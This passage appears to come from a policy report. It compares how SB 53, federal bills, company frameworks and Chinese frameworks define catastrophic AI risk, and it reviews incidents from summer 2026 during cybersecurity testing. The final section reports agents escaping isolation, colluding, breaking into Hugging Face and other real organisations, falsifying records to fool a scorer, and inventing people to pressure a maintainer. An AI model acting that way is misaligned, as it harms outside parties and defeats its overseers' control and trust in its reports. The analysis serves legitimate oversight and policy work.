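Finally, suppose six developers' models power trading agents that gradually learn to sell whenever the others sell. Over eighteen months the market sinks, and pension funds lose $300 billion on their shares. This fails in several ways at once:

- The law doesn't count a fall in the value of equity as loss of property.
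- Eighteen months of trading is hard to call a single incident.
- Selling shares isn't among the listed kinds of conduct.
- Each developer could argue that its own model didn't contribute materially, since the market would have sunk without it.

The last three problems would remain even if the funds had lost money on something other than shares. This harm is by far the largest of the three in dollars and the furthest from meeting the definition.

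### Fifty people or thousands

California's severity figures are far below those OpenAI chose for itself.

| Document | People killed or gravely hurt | Economic harm | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in property | Yes |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal duties | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | Yes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not required |
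| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | No general figure | No general figure | Not required |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, OpenAI's voluntary figures are at least 40 and 200 times California's. (Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning rather than adopting a statutory definition.)

Neither document gives reasons for its figures, but the most likely explanation is that they serve different purposes. OpenAI uses its figures to help select the dangers that require it to test every major model and, if necessary, hold one back, which is expensive. California's figures mostly determine what a developer has to write about and report. A low figure is much less of a burden when it leads to a document rather than a delay, and it suits a legislature that wanted early warning.

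The threshold of 50 could have been different. An earlier analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave it as more than 100 deaths.

California's law sets a lower severity figure than OpenAI's framework, but it is narrower in some respects. If a hundred separate attacks killed 40 people each, the 4,000 deaths would reach OpenAI's figure but not California's, because only the law requires the harm to come from a single incident. OpenAI's framework also covers cyberattacks that people direct.

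### A duty to publish and keep promises

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must follow the framework and review it every year. It can make material changes to the framework without anyone's approval, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

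Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessments of internal use, normally every three months. The developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

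Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Most types of incident are reportable only if they cause actual harm. For example, the theft of a model's weights would not be reportable as theft alone if nobody got hurt. The exception, which requires no actual harm, is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

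The law also forbids developers from punishing or silencing employees who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, so it might not help an employee who warned the Attorney General about the $900 million fraud, although California's general whistleblower law might.

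Judging by these duties, the problem is that outsiders don't know what developers are doing and that developers might not do what they said they would. The state hasn't set a level of danger that a developer may not exceed.

Suppose one company's framework accepts a 1-in-50 yearly chance of a catastrophe, and the company stays within that limit. Another company promises to keep the chance below 1 in 10,000 but knowingly releases a model with a 1-in-5,000 chance. Only the second company has clearly broken the law, even though its model's risk is a hundredth of what the first company's framework allows.

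In the law's defence, a company that published a figure of 1 in 50 would have to explain it to customers, journalists and legislators, and their reaction is supposed to put pressure on the company. But the law also gives careful companies some reason to promise less, and it depends on readers being able to tell a weak framework from a strong one, which is hard when many commitments are vague.

A large developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large. The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is at least €15 million.

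### Why the legislature chose transparency

In its findings, the legislature says that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of their reporting is "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. It expects a standard reporting requirement to give the government timely information, and the size thresholds to exempt smaller companies. It lists hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible catastrophes, which it attributes to "malicious uses and malfunctions". It also acknowledges that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care, which the act encourages but mostly doesn't define.

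In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who also wrote SB 53, and convened a group of experts to advise on what to do instead. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the new bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations with "a very light-touch approach".

The committee also lists changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made assessments of internal use confidential. They also added the exclusions for public information, federal activity and the value of equity. The pension funds in the invented case would therefore go uncounted partly because of a late compromise, and not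 necessarily because legislators thought market failures were harmless.

### Trusting and verifying

A year later, *Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examined how to put the law into practice. It argues that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early, and may leave society unprotected if they wait for proof. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because the companies have most of the expertise, and government bodies verify their claims.

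The report leaves several basic questions open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also says that California will need stronger independent evaluation and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. Some of its contributors now have a direct stake in the answers. One has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic, and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI.

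The law relies more on trust than on verification. It contains no routine inspections, and the independent audits were dropped. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to depend on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This reading of the text seems right, although the confidential summaries will at least give officials some information that could raise suspicion.

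From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine whom the law regulates. The state has no similar routine for reconsidering the definition of "catastrophic risk".

### From a single incident to self-improvement

New York and Illinois followed California's approach. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. These provisions make secrecy harder, but the act still treats secrecy as the main problem, as SB 53 does.

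The following July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. In November, California officials went beyond SB 53 by proposing emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI laboratories, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. These measures address problems that remain even if a company publishes a better framework. Emergency shutdowns are for cases where a developer can't or won't stop a dangerous model in time, and monitors are for cases where the developer's own account isn't reliable enough.

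Wiener now describes the problem differently. After winning a seat in Congress in November, he called METR's findings about the pace of research at Anthropic "very concerning" and said, "We need to slow this down". Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) reports that he wants mandatory testing, audits and a kill switch. It also reports that his opponents criticised the more than $3 million that a group with substantial funding from Anthropic spent supporting his campaign.

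SB 53's definition is a poor fit for the danger that worries him. A model that doubled the speed of AI research, as instructed, would injure nobody, damage no property and commit no act on the law's list. The definition would cover it only if it later led to a qualifying incident, and by then the developer might have built several more generations of models.

In Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, began with almost the same definition. It kept the 50 people, the $1 billion and the single incident, but changed some of the conditions around them:

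- It added cyber weapons to the kinds of weapon a model might help with, which closes much of the gap for attacks that people direct.
- It made any loss of control and any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights reportable, whether or not anyone got hurt.
- It identified large developers partly by what they spend. A laboratory with $400 million in annual revenue and $5 billion in annual spending on AI would escape California's main duties but not these.

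One change might have the opposite effect. SB 53 refers to "expert-level" help with weapons, while the July bill refers to help "that is not publicly available". If a rival's chatbot already offers everyone the same help, a developer could argue that the help is publicly available. A court might reject that argument because the bill's separate exclusion for public information still rules out foundation models as alternative sources.

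The July bill also set a standard for acceptable risk, which SB 53 doesn't. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, with each weighed by its size and likelihood. For example, a 1% chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people equals 100 expected deaths, so a model with that risk could pass if its medical uses would probably save 1,000 lives. This standard allows a model to be very dangerous if it is useful enough, and the people at risk may not be the ones who benefit.

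Licensed private organisations would judge whether the largest developers met this standard. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the arrangement because it avoids fixing technical standards in law and can adapt as capabilities change. The bill gives these organisations a reason to be careful. The government must revoke an organisation's licence if the models it verifies turn out not to meet the standard, unless the organisation had warned about the failing and the developer ignored it.

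The definition would also have divided power between the federal government and the states. A June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to Rep. Trahan's office, the July version blocked state rules only on the catastrophic risks covered by the bill, and left child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states. Under that version, adding a harm to the federal definition could stop states from regulating it, so someone who trusted California's government more than the federal government would have had a reason to keep the definition narrow.

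Trahan's revision in November changed both the definition and this trade-off. Hashim and colleagues report that it added recursive self-improvement as a new category of catastrophic risk and made the federal rules a floor, so that states could go further. The new category broadens the idea of a catastrophe from an event to a process. An official would have to judge how fast research is moving and whether people can still control it, without deaths or financial damage as evidence.

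*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but only the SAFE AI Act would directly address the pace of development. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require limits on how fast a developer's models improve or on the resources that go into them, though most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to come into force. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release, while the FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

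A more modest bill would, according to Rep. Whitesides's office, have the government track AI self-improvement. It treats the immediate problem as a lack of measurement. Tracking is a sensible first step if there is time to do more afterward.

### Security and competition

President Donald Trump's administration has mostly described AI as a contest that the United States must win and a matter of national security. In 2025 it called its national AI plan *Winning the Race* and renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (discussed in Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call.

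On this account, the danger is that an adversary gets ahead or turns an American model against American networks. Security agencies are then the natural reviewers, and delay carries its own risk because rivals may use the time. A voluntary review also fits, since developers and the government supposedly want the same thing. Harm without an adversary is harder to fit into this account, so the hypothetical market failure would be as difficult to include here as in SB 53's definition, though for a different reason.

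The term "security" can include loss of control, as it did in Britain. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal law published in the same week as the order, lists cyber offence, biological misuse, autonomy and alignment alongside "other threats to national security". The company also wanted Congress to adopt much of what the state laws contain and then override the states.

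The administration's practice has since become stricter than its language. Hashim and colleagues wrote in December that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise what the administration already does before releases. They report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. California's legislators had dropped independent audits from SB 53 fifteen months earlier.

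## Chinese frameworks for frontier AI risk

China's main guidance on AI risk has covered lost jobs, biased algorithms and foreign export controls, as well as weapons and loss of control over AI. It differs a good deal from the American and European documents, so it is useful for the comparison across places that Bacchi recommends.

*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the current version, came out on 14 September 2026, a year after version 2.0. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also regulates online content. The framework isn't mandatory, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), expects regulators to use it as a benchmark.

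### Risks sorted by origin

TC260 sorts risks into three classes according to where they come from:

- **Inherent risks** come from flaws in the technology, such as invented answers, biased algorithms, poisoned training data and faulty chips.
- **Application risks** arise in use, when people misuse AI or when an agent or robot goes wrong.
- **Derivative risks** are effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, and possibly AI escaping human control.

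According to Wen, version 1.0 concentrated on the first two classes, version 2.0 added derivative risks such as those to employment, and version 3.0 pays more attention to agents. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes version 2.0 on the falling demand for labour.

None of the three classes requires a harm to be sudden, measurable or very large, so they easily cover the slow loss of workers' bargaining power, which OpenAI's criteria would probably exclude. But including a harm doesn't ensure that anyone will do much about it. In the Chinese text of version 3.0, the technical countermeasures for all derivative risks take up about one page, while the appendix on agents takes up about nine. Page counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that the committee had more to recommend about agents.

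The framework also grades risks by the setting in which people use an AI system, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use. A power company's use of a model would presumably get a higher risk grade than a hobbyist's use of the same model, whereas the capability thresholds in most company frameworks would apply equally to both.

Loss of control appears in all three classes. Deceiving testers and acquiring resources without permission are inherent risks, an autonomous cyberattack is an application risk, and escape from human control is a derivative risk. The entry on cyberattacks describes an agent that, while pursuing a legitimate task, oversteps the rules and forms its own intention to attack. Google DeepMind's framework has no obvious place for that case.

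TC260 added "prevent loss of control" to its governing principles in version 2.0. The preface to version 3.0 adds that self-improving AI systems might develop faster than people can foresee or control. Official opinion seems to vary on how urgent this is. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, reports that a state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Anthropic, by contrast, chooses its threat models mainly by how bad the outcome would be.

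Version 3.0 also treats closed models as a safety problem. It acknowledges that users can strip the safeguards from an open model, but says that a closed model's developer designs the safeguards alone, under rules that outsiders can hardly audit. The Western company frameworks mostly treat keeping the weights secret as a safeguard.

### What the binding rules require

The rules that Chinese companies must follow define the problem more narrowly. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes the Interim Measures of 2023, which cover generative AI services for the public. A provider whose model has "public opinion or social mobilization capabilities" must register it and pass a security assessment before release. The provider must show, among other things, that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination and respects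 individual rights. A technical standard from April 2025 lists 31 risks to check, including risks related to content, commercial fairness and reliability.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules mainly target harms from content and security breaches, and that catastrophic risk has entered policy mostly through non-binding documents. Judging by the rules, the main problem is a model that spreads forbidden or unfair content to a large public, and social order is at stake whenever a model can influence many people at once. In China, a model's possible influence on the public triggers registration, whereas OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework.

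A registration rule that applies only to models with a public audience doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally. A Chinese laboratory could therefore automate its research without registering the model that did the work. Anthropic expects automated research to become dangerous first in internal use.

### Who has which duties

Version 3.0 gives model developers, service providers and users responsibilities for safety, with separate guidance for developing, deploying, operating and using AI. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from Chinese state media, describes companies as having the main responsibility. They should build safety into every step from design to withdrawal, while the government makes rules, sets standards and monitors. Li Yangchun, of a state research institute that helped draft the framework, describes a system that combines companies' own assessments,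 third-party verification and spot checks by regulators.

Users have a larger role than in most Western frameworks, which treat them mainly as customers or potential misusers. An interviewer in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) notes that version 3.0 prohibits certain conduct by people who download and use open models. This could reduce careless use, since a hospital that installs an open model may not know which precautions to take, but it would do little to stop someone who wanted to build a weapon. Sheehan and Singer had already described version 2.0's measure against the misuse of open models as weak.

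### Yellow lines and red lines

A second Chinese document is much closer to the Western ones. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable risk. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protection and oversight before continuing. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release.

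Much of the framework resembles its Western counterparts. It sets thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and tests models with benchmarks such as WMDP-Bio, which measures hazardous knowledge. One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Like some Western thresholds, it doesn't specify how much lower or compared with what, so a model that helped only as much as a good microbiology textbook could cross it.

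The main change is that the framework builds threat models from the environment in which a model operates, the source of the threat and the model's capability. For example, the same hacking skill is less worrying in a sealed test system than in an agent with access to a bank's network. The framework also sorts risks by their source into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. Because accidents are a separate category, the framework can cover a disaster even if no user meant harm and the model didn't resist human control.

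The laboratory's tests are broader than OpenAI's too. The project's website, AI45Lab, lists scheming, self-replication and collusion between AI agents to commit fraud among the seven risks it evaluates. Version 1.5 of the accompanying technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026), updates these tests rather than the framework itself. Its five subjects are cyber offence, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication (AI45Lab, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*). The last three concern what a model might do without anyone wanting it to.

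However, the framework is a non-binding template for other developers. The three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI) had not published frameworks when Zhang and colleagues wrote. Five other signatories had not either, so the failing isn't unique to Chinese companies. The same paper cites a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. Chinese developers may test more than they publish. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence without releasing the results.

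Concordia AI has tried to fill the gap by testing models itself. Its monitoring platform initially tracked 15 leading Chinese and Western developers on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that several models had crossed a key threshold. An outside organisation can produce such findings without a developer's consent, but it can't stop the developer from releasing a model.

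### AI risk as a national emergency

In February 2025, China's National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside dangers such as earthquakes and infectious diseases, and called for "mass monitoring and prevention" of all of them. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

Zhang and colleagues, whose proposal first appeared in 2025, want to make frontier safety frameworks part of this system. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases, and they match each with measures for AI:

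1. **Prevention and preparedness:** developers set capability thresholds and plan safeguards for each, and open channels for reporting incidents to the authorities.
2. **Monitoring and early warning:** developers and others test models regularly, and companies that rent out computing power watch for models copying themselves.
3. **Response and rescue:** developers restrict access to a dangerous model, and computing providers cut off its hardware.
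4. **Recovery and reconstruction:** investigators look for the causes without assigning blame, and staff rehearse for the next incident.

Because a frontier safety framework mostly serves the first two phases, the proposal would attach it to the existing registration system. To register a model, a company would have to maintain a framework with several thresholds above the model's current abilities and pass tests for catastrophic risk. The tests might come from Shanghai AI Laboratory. The government could let developers set their own thresholds, as in California, or prescribe safeguards for particular levels of risk.

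This would change who is responsible. An emergency plan is needed in case prevention fails, and somebody, most obviously the state, has to coordinate regulators, computing providers and rival laboratories. The developer would become one of several participants and would no longer be the only one judging its own model. It also could not quietly drop its promises and keep its registration. Zhang and colleagues cite Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause as a reason to make such policies binding.

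This view also suggests different safeguards. A company thinking about release will concentrate on tests and refusals, while an official thinking about disasters will ask who is on call overnight and whether anyone has practised shutting the system down. These are good questions, but most of the company frameworks above give them little attention. California has taken a small step in the same direction by sending incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services.

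The rapid spread of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in early 2026 showed how this can work on a small scale. China's national cybersecurity emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, and an industry alliance advised organisations to monitor it and shut it down if it behaved abnormally. Nearly all of these measures applied to the organisations using the agent.

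But the comparison with earthquakes has a serious weakness, because planners can reasonably take earthquakes as given and work on warning and rescue, whereas a dangerous model exists because a company trained it. Zhang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by putting prevention first, and compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Even so, registration comes just before public release, which is too late for a model that breaks out during testing. A developer's framework could cover that period, but the regulator would need a way to check the framework before registration.

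A slow fall in the demand for labour also has no clear point at which officials could declare an emergency. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as an exceptionally destructive event, with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and point out that this definition is consistent with SB 53. Their proposal would thus give legal force to the part of China's risk list that most resembles the American one, without changing the legal status of the employment risks. They also concede that frontier safety frameworks work best for dangers that people can anticipate and measure.

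### Choices and common ground

The Chinese documents make several features of the Western ones look like choices. A framework can cover slow harms and grade a model on more than its abilities. It can also treat a closed model's secrecy as a risk, and give duties to the people who deploy a model as well as the company that made it. A government can require an assessment before release, though neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code gives officials the power to approve or refuse the release.

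Chinese and Western frameworks both cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and both call for tests of the model and give the developer the main responsibility. The Shanghai framework and the emergency proposal draw openly on Western work, so their agreement with it is weak evidence that these are the real dangers. TC260's framework is somewhat better evidence, because it grew out of Chinese cybersecurity policy and still lists many of the same threats.

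Both sides also assume that development should go on. TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority", and Amodei rejects a general halt. Each side tends to put the danger of falling behind down to somebody else. The Trump administration worries about an adversary getting ahead, while version 3.0 lists as a supply chain risk that "individual countries" may use export controls to cut others off from chips and software. A measure that protects security in Washington is therefore a source of risk in Beijing. (China announced AI export controls of its own in October, as Concordia AI reported.)

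The entry on export controls shows that TC260 recognises a foreign government as a possible source of AI risk. The framework's five governing principles give the Chinese state the role of supervisor, and none of them identifies it as a possible source of harm. If officials used AI to track critics or to decide who may travel, the principles give no one outside the government responsibility for stopping them. The principles mention public oversight, but as one part of a system for governing how others develop and use AI.

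The treatment of content adds to this omission. The framework counts it as a failure if an attacker gets a model to produce illegal information, and the state decides what is illegal. A model that refused to discuss a banned protest would therefore be working properly, and the framework would not count the person who wanted to know about it as harmed. Zhang and colleagues cite research on the tensions that arise because the Chinese government regulates AI, invests in it, supplies it and buys it. A document written under the government's guidance cannot easily present the government's own purchases as a danger.

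The American documents have a similar omission. SB 53 excludes harm from the federal government's lawful activity, and that government likewise decides much of what is lawful. But California wrote the exclusion into the law, so critics can cite the clause and ask legislators to remove it.

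## The incidents of summer 2026 during safety testing

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI models had attacked real organisations or people during cybersecurity tests. Developers use these tests to learn how dangerous a model is before they release it.

### The three disclosures

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well they can exploit software flaws. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined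 the attack.

In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) dates the main intrusion to 11–13 July. The agents obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, though OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

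The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to attack a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told them in the prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

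- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
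- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

AISI published its own disclosure, *Incident Report* (2026), on 4 August. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise in late July, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so no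 model had escaped.

On the same day, OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had broken into a real website during a test at Irregular. Meta disclosed a similar incident that week, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

### How well the frameworks covered them

In all of these incidents, the models were run by researchers doing their jobs, and no malicious user was involved. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the other models ran in configurations unavailable to the public. The testers had deliberately switched off some safeguards, because they could learn little about how well a model could attack if it refused to try. Common safeguards against misuse, such as user checks and account bans, would not have helped.

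Loss of control is a better description, but it does not fit all three cases equally well. It fits OpenAI's well, since the agents acted against the company's intentions for days before anyone stopped them. It fits Anthropic's less well, because the company had told its models to attack a target and they attacked the wrong one. AISI contained its agents within an hour of the first alert, although their unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier.

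Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the other main documents in force in July cover such events to different degrees. The verdicts in this table are inferences from the documents' wording.

| Document | Nearest provision | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Sabotage by misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Poor. The row concerns systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets |
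| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Cyberattacks, including by a misaligned model | Partial. Full safeguards apply during development only at the Critical level |
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.1 | Cyberattacks, and a model's ability to evade oversight | Poor. The cyberattack level assumes a human attacker |
| Meta's framework, second version | Losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment | Partial. Meta's scenario is about abilities that emerge too fast to test |
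| xAI's framework, June version | Loss of control, and cyberattacks by "adversarial parties" | Partial. The December version's "a rogue AI" was closer |
| Cohere's framework | Insecure systems and misuse in a customer's business | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Loss of control, sandboxes and incident reports | Fairly good, but the full assessment comes just before a model goes on the market |
| California's SB 53 | A model evading its developer's control | Poor. The harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
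| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI's framework | Loss of control and accidents, assessed partly by the model's environment | Good, but the document is only a template |

OpenAI had identified the behaviour before the incidents. Its Research Categories include undermining safeguards and long-range autonomy, but they have no thresholds, so neither could have triggered a safeguard. Version 3.0 of the Chinese government-backed framework, published after the incidents, describes the behaviour most closely, as an agent that goes from a legitimate task to an attack.

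One of SB 53's reporting rules might still apply because it does not require actual harm. It covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring. METR found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions to fool an automated scorer. The rule exempts tests designed to provoke deception, but ExploitGym is a test of hacking. OpenAI may therefore have had to report the incident to California, depending on whether a scorer counts as monitoring and how much the risk increased.

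### What each organisation thought had gone wrong

Anthropic changed its explanation twice in six weeks. In July it considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. Under this explanation, the models attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the exercise, so the remedy is to seal the test environment and write clearer prompts.

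On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues". The first alignment issue was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The second was a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

In the September assessment, Anthropic admitted that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If an honest mistake had caused the attack, one would expect stronger hints to have changed the model's behavior more. A sealed environment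 would have prevented the harm without changing the model's readiness to cause it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, attributes the incident to misalignment, missing safeguards and a slow response. The misalignment included cheating, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and agents adopting one another's goals. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then went ahead because another agent had posted "GO". OpenAI already had the missing safeguards but had not put them in place. It found that its late-August monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

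The slow response is the most awkward part of OpenAI's explanation. In late May, a team noticed agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline and fixed some flaws. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. Either a better-behaved model or a rule requiring someone to stop the run would have prevented all this.

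AISI put much of the blame on its own choices. It had left internet access open, had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, and hadn't told the agents what they could do online. It had once judged this an acceptable risk and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Some tasks were also misconfigured so that success seemed to require going beyond the rules. AISI didn't think this was the whole explanation, because agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

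The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* traced the problem to "the evaluation supply chain", because the same outside partner, Irregular, had built all four tests in Anthropic's incidents. If so, the main remedy would be standards for testing companies. This explanation fits the Irregular incidents well, but it doesn't cover OpenAI's Hugging Face evaluation, which was run internally, or AISI's, which used its own research environment.

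All three organisations found that agents went beyond what they were allowed to do when they couldn't complete a task. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198. The agents could get the right answers by cheating within hours, but they kept going because they thought the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so attacking another company did not raise their scores.

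### The independent reviews

On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, published the outside assessment that OpenAI had promised. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had first said that the agents were stealing the answers.

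The review has important limits, most of which METR states. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR wrote that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. There was so much data that the researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". The main limit is that the review did not cover OpenAI's investigation, its planned remedies or the earlier incidents in training. METR could therefore test the explanation that the models were misaligned, but not that OpenAI had missed its chances to stop them.

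In September, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents over eight weeks, with an option to extend. The agreement allowed METR to see transcripts from outside the incident period and speak to staff, who could share confidential information. AISI also intended to have METR review its incident. METR does not appear to have published either review yet.

### What changed afterwards

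OpenAI paused some training, deactivated and encrypted the prototype, isolated its research systems more strictly, and widened its monitoring. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if it triggers one of the most serious alerts and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The incident was one reason for the pause, and Astra's possible Critical rating was another. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

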